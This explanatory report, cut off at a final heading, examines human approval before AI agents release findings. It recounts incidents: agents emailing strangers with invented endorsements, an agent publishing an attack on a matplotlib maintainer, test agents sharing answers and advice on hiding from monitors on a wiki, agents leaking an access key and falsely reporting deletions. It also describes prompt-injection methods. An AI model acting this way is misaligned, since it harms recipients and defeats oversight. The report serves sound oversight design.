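# Human Approval Before AI Agents Submit, Publish or Share Their Findings

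## What does it mean for a person to approve an agent's findings?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, people don't agree on an exact definition, but agents usually plan and act with some independence towards a goal that a user sets. Agents now search software for security flaws, write code and papers, and draft messages, often faster than anyone can read the results. One common response is to let the agent prepare such work freely and have a person decide whether it goes out.

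The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The recipient is whoever gets the output, such as a journal editor, the public, or a software maintainer (someone who looks after a program and decides what goes into it). A finding is a result that the agent presents as true and worth acting on, such as a software flaw or the outcome of an experiment. Promotion is the decision to move a finding from the operator's private workspace to an outside recipient.

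### Why submitting, publishing and sharing belong together

Submitting a bug report, publishing a paper and emailing a spreadsheet to a client all put a copy somewhere the operator does not control. An operator can use a backup to restore a file that an agent deleted from the operator's own disk, but if the agent emails the file to a stranger, the operator can only ask the stranger to delete it. IMDA draws nearly the same contrast between an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, and one that emails outside parties. It lists sending communications as irreversible, along with permanently deleting data and making payments.

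*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to get explicit approval before publishing content, but classes sending an email as a "recoverable" action, which the agent may take while notifying the user. That seems reasonable for a note to a colleague, who can be trusted to ignore it on request, but it is hard to defend for an email explaining how to exploit an unfixed flaw.

Whether an act counts as a promotion depends on where it sends the findings, not on the command used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's AI model, Claude, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which would have changed who could read it. An automated check blocked the attempt.

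Operators can correct a release, but a correction adds to the public record without erasing what came before. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes this for the company's public ledger of flaws that Claude found. If Anthropic withdraws a finding after revealing it, the entry keeps its identifier and gains a dated mark. An advisory number that Anthropic published by mistake stays visible, struck through.

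### One suspected flaw, from candidate to release

Suppose a security company runs an agent on an open-source library for reading image files, which many other programs use. The agent reads the code and notices that one function copies an image's caption into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the caption fits. It records this as a suspected flaw. The finding is now a *candidate*, meaning nobody has checked it yet. The agent can create candidates without permission, and it may create hundreds.

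Next the agent builds an image with an overlong caption. A validator, an automated test that a finding must pass, opens the image with the library on an isolated machine. The library crashes, and crashes again on a second run, so the validator moves the finding to *reproduced*. No person has acted so far, and the test shows only that this file crashes this version of the library.

A security researcher at the company then checks whether an attacker could actually get such an image in front of a victim, and whether the maintainers have known about the problem for months. If the flaw passes these checks, the researcher marks it *reviewed*. Otherwise, the researcher sends it back or drops it.

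Before the report can go out, somebody with the authority to speak for the company must still decide that this text should go to these maintainers now, and only that person can move the finding to *approved*. In a small firm the researcher may also be the approver, but the two judgements differ, because a flaw can be real while the report on it is premature or addressed to the wrong people. Approval can also transfer responsibility, as a human expert's signature does in *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for software designs that agents draft. Each document in that workflow names the agent as its source until the expert has reviewed it.

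Once a person approves the finding, the company's mail system sends the report and the finding is *released*. The agent should not have a password or key that would let it send the report earlier. After release, the company can issue a correction or a withdrawal, but it cannot return the finding to an earlier state.

Real operators divide the work in similar ways. Google's flaw-finding agent Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and a human expert checked the flaws before Google reported them, according to a company spokesperson's remarks in Dataconomy (2025). Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws as of November 2, 2026, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. The firms confirmed 6,009 of those as real, a true positive rate of 94.2%. Even a single operator may have more than one path to release. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had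 received, Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly, without going through the firms, and it warns that this group may contain false positives.

The names of the states also vary and can be misleading. In *Architecture & Multi-Agent Design*, Chudi describes a home-made system for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The software marks a finding "reviewed" once its confidence score reaches 0.70, and a person approves or rejects the submission only after that.

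Findings about software flaws are usually released twice, to different recipients. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately, then allows time for a fix before publishing the details. For reports from January 1, 2027 onward, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or until a fix arrives if that is sooner. Before then, the limit is 90 days.

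The agent in the example also reads code that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads to make it serve someone other than its operator. A contributor to the image library could use a hidden code comment to instruct any AI that reads it to post its notes on a public page. A person who checks where the notes are going before they are released has a chance to notice the change.

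Each move from one state to the next should leave an entry in an audit log, a lasting record of what the agent did, what people approved, who approved it and what evidence they had. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reproduces such a log from a company's email agent. The log's entries show that the agent finished writing an email, that this met the condition for asking a person, and that the system then stopped to wait for an answer.

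### Approving, watching and sampling

In the example, a person approved the release before it happened. An operator could instead have someone watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, or let releases go out and have someone inspect a sample of them later. Resaro's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, a company glossary entry, calls these three approaches pre-decision oversight, real-time intervention and post-decision review.

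"Human in the loop" can mean that a person approves each release, watches the agent or samples its output, so the phrase alone is not very informative. The 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on the European Commission's website separate human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, but later usage is looser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines the term as covering people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. When an operator says there is a human in the loop, a useful test is whether the release would have gone ahead if that person had done nothing. It would have if the person was only watching or sampling, but not if they had to approve each release.

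IMDA describes a scale of human involvement. At one end, a human approves every action. At the other, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. In between, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, or only at critical ones. One operator can use several levels at once. Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review is realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before anything happens, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

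Dayos can review only a sample of the password resets because each one is reversible, so an error found at the next audit has done no lasting damage. A released finding is not reversible. Sampling can still show an operator how often its agent errs, but by then a maintainer may already have spent a day on a false report.

A person watching an agent may not be able to intervene in time. Sending a message takes an instant, and IMDA warns that the speed of agents makes it difficult to stop unauthorised actions before they cause harm. Some systems therefore make the agent stop by itself. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes escalation triggers, which let an agent run alone until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, stops it and alerts a person. In those cases, the action in effect needs a person's approval before it happens.

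### Permission prompts and approval gates

Much of the evidence on human approval comes from permission prompts, which are requests for a user to approve one step of an agent's work, such as running a command, rather than its findings. Anthropic built its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, repeatedly clicking to approve these requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

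An approval gate is a technical stop that holds an output until an authorised reviewer releases it. An agent might ask the user for permission a hundred times while producing a report, but the report goes to the gate only once. Each permission prompt typically shows the user one command in the middle of a task, while a reviewer at the gate can see the finished work and the evidence for it. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for enforcing approvals, uses the example of an agent that proposes a change to a program. A reviewer examines the altered lines, the test results, the output of automated code analysis and the project's policies before the change joins the main code.

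Operators can drop approval prompts and still have a person review the agent's work at the end. Adobe and Nuro, two Anthropic customers, run Claude Code in a mode where an automated check replaces most prompts, and their engineers still receive the finished code changes for review.

People also behave differently depending on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Neither figure is a catch rate, the share of bad outputs or actions that a reviewer stops. Most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be correct, and people reject plans over taste as well as errors. Still, the gap is so wide that results about prompts can't safely be applied to gates. Reviewers at a gate might do better, because they face fewer requests, or worse, because a polished report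 is longer and more persuasive than a line of code.

Approval means different things in different papers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses "approval gate" for a filter on every action an agent takes, in which fixed rules block some actions, allow others and leave the rest to a human. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing scientific manuscripts, requires approval before work can continue past any of its many gates, which run from the scope of the study to final release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes approval steps that only record a click and have no effect on the action that follows.

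### Where people disagree

LLVM, an open-source compiler project, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review whatever an AI generates before asking project members to look at it. This rule covers code, design proposals, comments and vulnerability reports. LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. The main reason for these rules is that unreviewed output leaves maintainers, whose time is scarce, to do the checking. LLVM has allowed one exception, a bot that helps maintain some of its build files.

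Others would require human approval only in risky cases. IMDA considers continuous oversight of everything impractical at scale and recommends approval at significant checkpoints. HackerOne (2026), a security company, logs its agents' decisions and by default requires a person to verify those with real consequences, such as paying out a bounty. For outside releases, their position may be closer to LLVM's than it seems, since IMDA counts sending communications among the irreversible actions that call for approval.

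Another view is that automated review is already the better check. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's automated classifier stopped 89%. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison that, for the company's main concerns, such as prompt injection and data theft, the risks of automated review are "far lower than the average human reviewer". If the same were true when agents release their findings, requiring human approval would add delay and false comfort. Mitchell and colleagues agree that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, but they would help the overseer, for instance with enforced breaks and planted errors that test attention.

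Anthropic does not fully apply its own argument. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it says a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed the findings in the vulnerability reports it sends to maintainers.

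## What has happened when agents released things without approval?

Between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, agents emailed strangers, published an attack on a volunteer programmer, posted bad technical advice inside Meta and filled other people's websites with messages, apparently without anyone approving the releases. The failures fall into four kinds: false content, unwanted contact, harm to a named person and exposed secrets. An approval gate would have stopped some easily, but others would have needed a reviewer with the right information, or a gate where few operators would think to put one.

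### The AI Village emails

Sage, a US non-profit, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat. Each agent has a computer, internet access and an email account. Staff give the agents a new goal most weeks and rarely intervene. In late 2025, one goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made a web tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits. That agent and three other Claude agents wrote to charities to promote the tool. For another goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

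Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account, reports that these four agents attempted about 300 emails over two weeks, most of them with factual errors. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Heifer International was the only charity to answer, and two of its representatives separately turned the tool down. One agent told the others that Heifer had refused the tool but had also "validated" it. Over tens of further emails, the claim grew until the agents were writing that Heifer had adopted the tool or was deploying it worldwide. The emails about the game contained invented testimonials and user numbers.

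Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' written reasoning. One agent's memory file contained both Heifer's refusal and the claim of an endorsement. A reviewer who could see Heifer's two replies would have caught the false claim at once, but one who saw only the finished email would have found a plausible endorsement from a real charity. Checking only the first few messages would not have worked well either, because in the emails about the game, most of the agents began accurately and drifted into making things up after five to ten messages.

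In December 2025, when the agents could still email strangers, the problem was unwanted contact. On December 22, the staff asked them to do as many random acts of kindness as they could, counting only acts that the recipient confirmed as welcome. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and educators, according to AI Digest's timeline page *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). An AI model wrote the page's narrative, which may contain errors. The running count had reached 157 acts by Christmas Day, but the page mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

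One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike posted it on the social network Bluesky with a reply saying he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's public transcripts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent had found Pike's address in public code records and typed the message over several sessions. It then confirmed that the email had gone out by checking that the count in the Sent folder rose from 58 to 59, but it didn't check whether Pike would want the email. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, also got a thank-you note and replied, "Stop."

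Willison thought agents would obviously make mistakes, and blamed the operator for letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that the agents need some contact with the outside world for the project to learn how well they do real tasks. He expected that the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but conceded that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. He also thought the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions earlier, during the poverty goal.

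A human reviewer might have approved the first thank-you notes. Pike was not objecting to a factual error, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would have had no reason to hold the email, and the staff who would have reviewed it had misjudged how people would react. But they would have noticed the volume, since it is hard to approve hundreds of thank-you notes in four days without realising that they amount to a mass mailing.

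The staff then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. When the agents started preparing code contributions to other people's projects instead, the staff ruled those out too. They later added an approval step, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. Before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text. The staff approve the message only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient, because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents may still answer people who wrote to them first.

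This step depends on the agents following their instructions, so it is weaker than a technical block. Willison had pointed out in December that an agent with free use of a computer can sign up for another email account.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging accounts. It had responded to an issue labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which Shambaugh had written up so that new programmers could learn on something easy. Matplotlib also requires a human in the loop for new code.

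The agent then published a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in reply to the closure. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". Mossdorf's *WTF* quotes the agent's complaint that its 36% speed improvement was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25% improvement was fine. The agent posted an apology a day later, but the blog post attacking Shambaugh stayed online.

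Some readers believed the agent's post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the post. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. Ars took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The article had human authors, but that did not ensure that anyone checked it before publication.

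The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month, and Shambaugh published parts of the operator's statement. The operator had asked the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. The agent's progress reports therefore went straight to the public. When the agent passed on a comment about one of its contributions, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

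The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and The Decoder reported that the operator had apologised to Shambaugh. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The agent ran for six more days. It stopped being active on the code-sharing site GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

An anonymous statement is weak evidence, and Shambaugh treats it as such. He puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an AI at 5%. If the operator wanted the attack published, requiring approval would not have stopped it, because the operator would have approved it. If the agent acted alone, the requirement would have shown the operator the post before it was published. The operator might not have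 read it, though, since they had dismissed many of the agent's questions.

The agent had written rules in a personality file, including instructions not to be an "asshole", to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained no instruction to be malicious. Because the instruction to behave well was general, the agent had to decide what counted as behaving well, and nobody checked the result before the agent released it.

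### Agents under test in a laboratory

In the same month, researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere tested six agents that also ran on OpenClaw (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*). They gave the agents email accounts, file storage, a chat server and the ability to run commands, then invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed libellous claims to other agents.

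These agents answered routine email on their own and referred unusual or suspicious messages to their owners. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to the owner. This undermines any approval rule that lets the agent decide when to ask. An operator who wants to see all outgoing messages has to hold every message for review, including those the agent classes as routine.

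In several cases the agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One researcher gave an agent a made-up password to keep secret, and the agent revealed that the secret existed but not what it was. The researcher then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually disabled its own email client, without properly verifying that the secret was gone. More generally, Shapira and colleagues found that agents reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. A reviewer who trusted such a report could approve a file that still contained the secret, so the reviewer needs to see the file itself.

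The set-up was laxer than a careful operator would choose. The agents could run any command, and Shapira and colleagues did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The researchers were surprised that the agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. MJ Rathbun had also brought comments to its operator, at least some of the time, but the operator was not willing to answer.

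### Wrong advice on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent also posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which had seen internal communications and an incident report. The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For nearly two hours, employees could reach sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see.

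Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level of severity, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. A spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026). Meta also said that the employee who acted on the advice should have checked it first.

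That is a reasonable point, because the agent only gave advice, and bad advice from a human colleague could have caused the same trouble. But it leaves out the engineer who ran the agent. The engineer had asked for an analysis and never got to decide whether to post it. An approval gate would have given the engineer that decision and a chance to notice the mistake or mark the answer as unverified. The engineer might still have missed the mistake, since someone who asks an agent to work out a technical question may not know the answer.

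The case also shows that what counts as "outside" needs some thought. The post never left Meta, so a company that required approval only for messages to outsiders would not have held it for review. But the colleague who had asked the question still received an unchecked analysis as advice to act on.

### The German wiki

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing began writing on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. They used its pages to swap answers and tips for the evaluation tasks OpenAI had set them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, including advice on cheating in the tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

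The wiki's maintainers had to deal with this without knowing what it was. In Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from June 16. The activity stopped on June 22 but briefly resumed at the start of July.

The public learned of the incident more than two months later, and not from OpenAI. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity, according to *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, an Outlook Business article relaying Reuters' reporting. About half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI. Reuters also reported that people at the company had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story, and denied that its legal team had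 discouraged an investigation.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI considered the edits a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had acted against human intentions, and thought them similar to cases it had already described publicly. OpenAI accepted that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when the report arrived.

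With an approval gate, the agents' first request to post on the wiki would have been a warning, because they had no legitimate reason to publish test answers on a stranger's website. Nobody would have needed to approve all 15,000 edits one at a time. A gate would have been difficult to apply in practice, though, because OpenAI had authorised these agents to use the web, and an agent can read and edit an open wiki through the same browser. An operator who allows browsing has to separate reading from editing before a gate can hold only the edits.

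### An access key in a public log

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites the agents had used after the wiki story. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits that agents made to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, adding links to help one another with tasks. It also describes simple text-sharing sites where they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Researchers attribute this activity to OpenAI's agents, and the company did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment.

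The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that the agents had also picked up access keys (passcodes that let software use an online service) that people had left exposed on the web. The agents used the keys to fetch data from an FBI crime statistics site. While doing this, they requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page recorded those requests, so anyone could read the agents' crime-data queries and one user's access key there.

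The direct damage was probably small, because the crime figures were already public and, as the researchers stressed, the agents had not broken into a private FBI database. But the key belonged to someone else, and the agents had copied it to another public place.

An ordinary approval gate would probably have missed this release. The agents released the key by requesting a web page, not by emailing it or posting it on a forum, and a computer that neither they nor OpenAI controlled kept a public record of the request. To catch this, a gate would have to cover every web request that carries data out, and no person can read tens of thousands of those. A filter that automatically blocks anything resembling a key is a more realistic defence here.

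### What a reviewer would have had to notice

The four kinds of failure would have put different demands on a reviewer, and some cases belong to more than one kind.

| Kind of failure | Cases | What a reviewer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| False content | AI Village emails to charities and journalists; the Meta forum answer | The evidence behind each claim, or enough expertise to test the advice |
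| Unwanted contact | AI Village thank-you notes; edits to the German and chemistry wikis | A sense of what recipients want, and a count of how many messages are going out |
| Harm to a named person | The post about Shambaugh; libellous claims passed between agents in the laboratory | Willingness to read the text and refuse it |
| Exposed secrets | The key in Vanderbilt's log; disclosures by agents in the laboratory | Sight of the actual data going out, by every route |

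Accuracy is the main concern only in the first row. If an operator tells reviewers to look for factual errors and judges them by how many they find, the reviewers could score well and still approve a thousand accurate emails to people who do not want them.

### Why the cases cannot show how common this is

These cases became public for unusual reasons. The AI Village publishes its transcripts, Shambaugh writes a blog that journalists read, someone gave The Information access to Meta's internal messages, and volunteers went searching for OpenAI's agents. If a small company's agent sent an email without approval and the recipient deleted it, there would be no such public record. No one can calculate a failure rate either, because no one counts the unapproved releases that cause no trouble.

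The large figures can mislead too. The 15,000 wiki edits came from one operator's tests on one site, so they are closer to one failure repeated many times than to thousands of separate failures. In the laboratory study, Shapira and colleagues looked for proof that serious weaknesses exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur. They also invited people to attack the agents, which most ordinary users do not do.

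The evidence on how often this happens is mostly anecdotal. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that appear to come from someone telling an AI to find 500 writers and send each a customised pitch. This account covers only one writer's inbox, and the people behind the emails may well have approved the mailing. Reports of software flaws are easier to count, because the people who receive them have to check whether each flaw is real.

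## Why check before release instead of correcting afterwards?

The main arguments for checking before release are that many releases are irreversible, publishing details of a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, an agent can repeat one error thousands of times, and the operator knows things that the recipient does not. The drawback is that checking everything takes more of the operator's time than correcting only the outputs that turn out to be bad.

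### Releases that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rate agents' actions by how far someone could reverse them. They say the earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, the person restoring it already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An email to the wrong person fails the last condition as soon as it arrives.

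For this reason, *Parallax* (2026) calls for human approval of irreversible actions on outside systems, even though its security design lets an operator restore whatever an agent overwrites or deletes.

Correction depends on somebody noticing the error. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an agent that is unsure typically carries on silently and leaves no record of the assumption it made. The operator then has nothing to look up, and a stranger who gets a mistaken email may simply delete it.

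Even an operator who learns of an error may have no procedure for repairing it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Thirty-seven clearly described records of what the agent did, but only two clearly described a means of recovery, and only one clearly described a way for affected people to challenge an action. Operators may have procedures they don't publish, so this is weak evidence about what they do.

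Irreversibility matters when an error would be serious. A thank-you note cannot be unsent, for example, but most do no harm. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat severity as a separate question.

### Details that help attackers

In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, became public before the fix was released. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's account. On October 20 the flaws' identifiers began to spread online, without technical details, and the project moved its release up a day, to October 21. That evening Calif, the security firm that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and copies spread before Calif deleted it. The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the fix early so that it could prepare, published software containing it more than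 six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could then study what had changed while other users still had no fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that decoy servers Amazon runs to observe attackers recorded several attempts to exploit the flaws in the twelve hours before the official release. The leak can't explain every attempt, because one dates from October 17. Amazon could not say whether the attempts would have worked on real systems.

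The damage is also disputed. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts considered the threat overblown. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attackers installing backdoors and destructive tools, but those campaigns date back only to October 30, after the fix was available. The early details let attackers start sooner, but it is unclear how much harm that caused.

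Attackers may need very little detail to exploit a bug. Willison (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, saw automated probes within about ten minutes of a patch being posted for public discussion. Madhavapeddy then showed that his own agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. A reviewer therefore can't make a report safe to publish just by removing the attack code, since its title may reveal enough.

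Google's security researchers observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the security flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers were using one of these, a flaw that an AI agent had found in remote-access software, within four days of its publication. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because many of the disclosed flaws became public after a fix existed, so we can't infer from it what would happen if agents routinely published unfixed ones.

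### Errors that repeat

Someone emailing charities by hand may get a puzzled reply after the tenth email and stop. An agent can send the whole batch before anyone replies, so the operator's correction comes too late for every recipient. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, describes a criminal campaign in which hundreds of agents attacked print-management servers. Once the campaign launched, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, too fast for anyone to step in after the first break-in and prevent the rest.

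This is a good argument for limiting volume, but a human check is only one way to do that. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* lists rate limits and budget caps among ways to contain damage from an agent. If an agent could send only ten messages a day, the operator would have time to learn from the first complaints. A rate limit would not help with a single email that reveals an unfixed flaw, because the first message does all the damage.

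A large volume also makes review harder, because no one will read a thousand emails carefully. An operator could instead hold the whole batch, read a random sample and check the recipient list. The sample should come from the entire batch, since the AI Village agents were accurate at first and made things up later.

### What the operator knows

The operator can find out what the agent was told to do, what it read, which tests failed and how many similar messages are waiting to go out. The recipient usually sees only the finished text. A charity cannot tell that the email it received is one of 300, and a maintainer reading a confidently worded report of a flaw cannot tell that the agent never ran the test described there.

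But recipients often know more about whether a finding is true. *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes how an engineer at the PHP Foundation used AI to look for flaws in packages that other people maintain. The engineer reports that every maintainer who got in touch offered to check the findings themselves, so the engineer could concentrate on producing tests that triggered each problem and let the maintainers decide whether it was a security flaw, an ordinary bug or a mistake. However, these maintainers had volunteered, unlike those who receive unchecked reports they didn't ask for.

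The operator therefore has the greatest advantage in judging where a finding came from, who should get it and when. Even on these questions, an approver may have the wrong information. The person whose forum post helped spread the PHP news later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. That person deliberately chose to publish, and an approver with the same false information would probably have made the same decision.

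### Honest error, prompt injection and misuse

Bad outputs have three main sources, and a single approver can help with only two of them.

An agent makes an honest error when it tries to do what the operator wants and gets it wrong. It might report a flaw that does not exist, or send a real one to the wrong project. An approver can prevent this if the evidence is available and there is time to read it. When an automated system finds a flaw, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* requires a security engineer to review the disclosure before OpenAI releases it.

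In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions that redirect the agent, but the approver still works for the operator and has good reason to refuse. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded test runs, including 29 in which an injected attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule, which distinguished only between reading and writing, would have required it in 18. Catching the other 11 required treating a web request as a possible way to send data out. The replay shows when a person would have been asked for approval, but not whether they would have made the right decision.

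Automated defences against injection have improved too. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models running with automated review. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that might still work. The injected instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running a program's tests, but the tool they tell it to fetch them with secretly steals data. A human approver could easily miss this as well, because fetching files before a test is normal.

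Misuse is different because the person running the agent wants the bad output. In the print-server campaign, a single operator directed agents that compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, by the security firm GreyNoise's count. If the software had required human approval, the operator would have given it.

Stopping misuse requires someone the operator does not control. Inside a company, that can be a second approver, preferably one who does not report to the first. For a person working alone, it has to be the recipient, such as a maintainer who declines a contribution or an editor who rejects a paper. The victim of a break-in cannot refuse in this way. An AI company can also train its model to refuse, but the user can switch models. When Claude Fable refused Madhavapeddy's request to find the exploit, he used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead.

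The agents that filled the German wiki with test answers do not fit neatly into any of these categories. They were trying to get better scores by means OpenAI had not asked for, and no outsider had redirected them. As far as approval is concerned, the case resembles prompt injection, because an honest approver at OpenAI would have had good reason to refuse.

### A cost test

Whether review is worthwhile depends on a few quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an output is bad, and *L* the loss remaining after any later correction if a bad output is released. Without review, the expected loss is *p·L* per output. A reviewer who catches a fraction *c* of bad outputs prevents *p·c·L* of this.

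Review costs *R* in the reviewer's time and *D* in delay. Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction. If they wrongly reject a share *f* of good outputs, each worth *V*, this costs another *(1−p)·f·V* on average. Review therefore pays when:

*p·c·L > R + D + (1−p)·f·V*

As a hypothetical example, suppose 6% of an agent's reports are bad, each bad report released causes a $2,000 loss, review and delay together cost $50 per report, and the reviewer never rejects a good report. Without review, the expected loss is $120 per report. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad reports reduces that loss by $108, which is more than the $50 cost. A reviewer who catches 13.6% reduces it by about $16, so the operator would do better without review. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches about 42% of bad reports.

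The 13.6% is the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers on permission prompts, used here only as an example of a weak reviewer.

*L* should include losses to other people. Most of the harm from a false report falls on the maintainer who spends a day on it, but the operator has to provide the review that would have prevented it, so an operator that counts only its own losses will review too little. *L* is also an average over many harmless errors and a few disastrous ones, so an operator that has not yet had a disaster may underestimate it.

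### The case for releasing first

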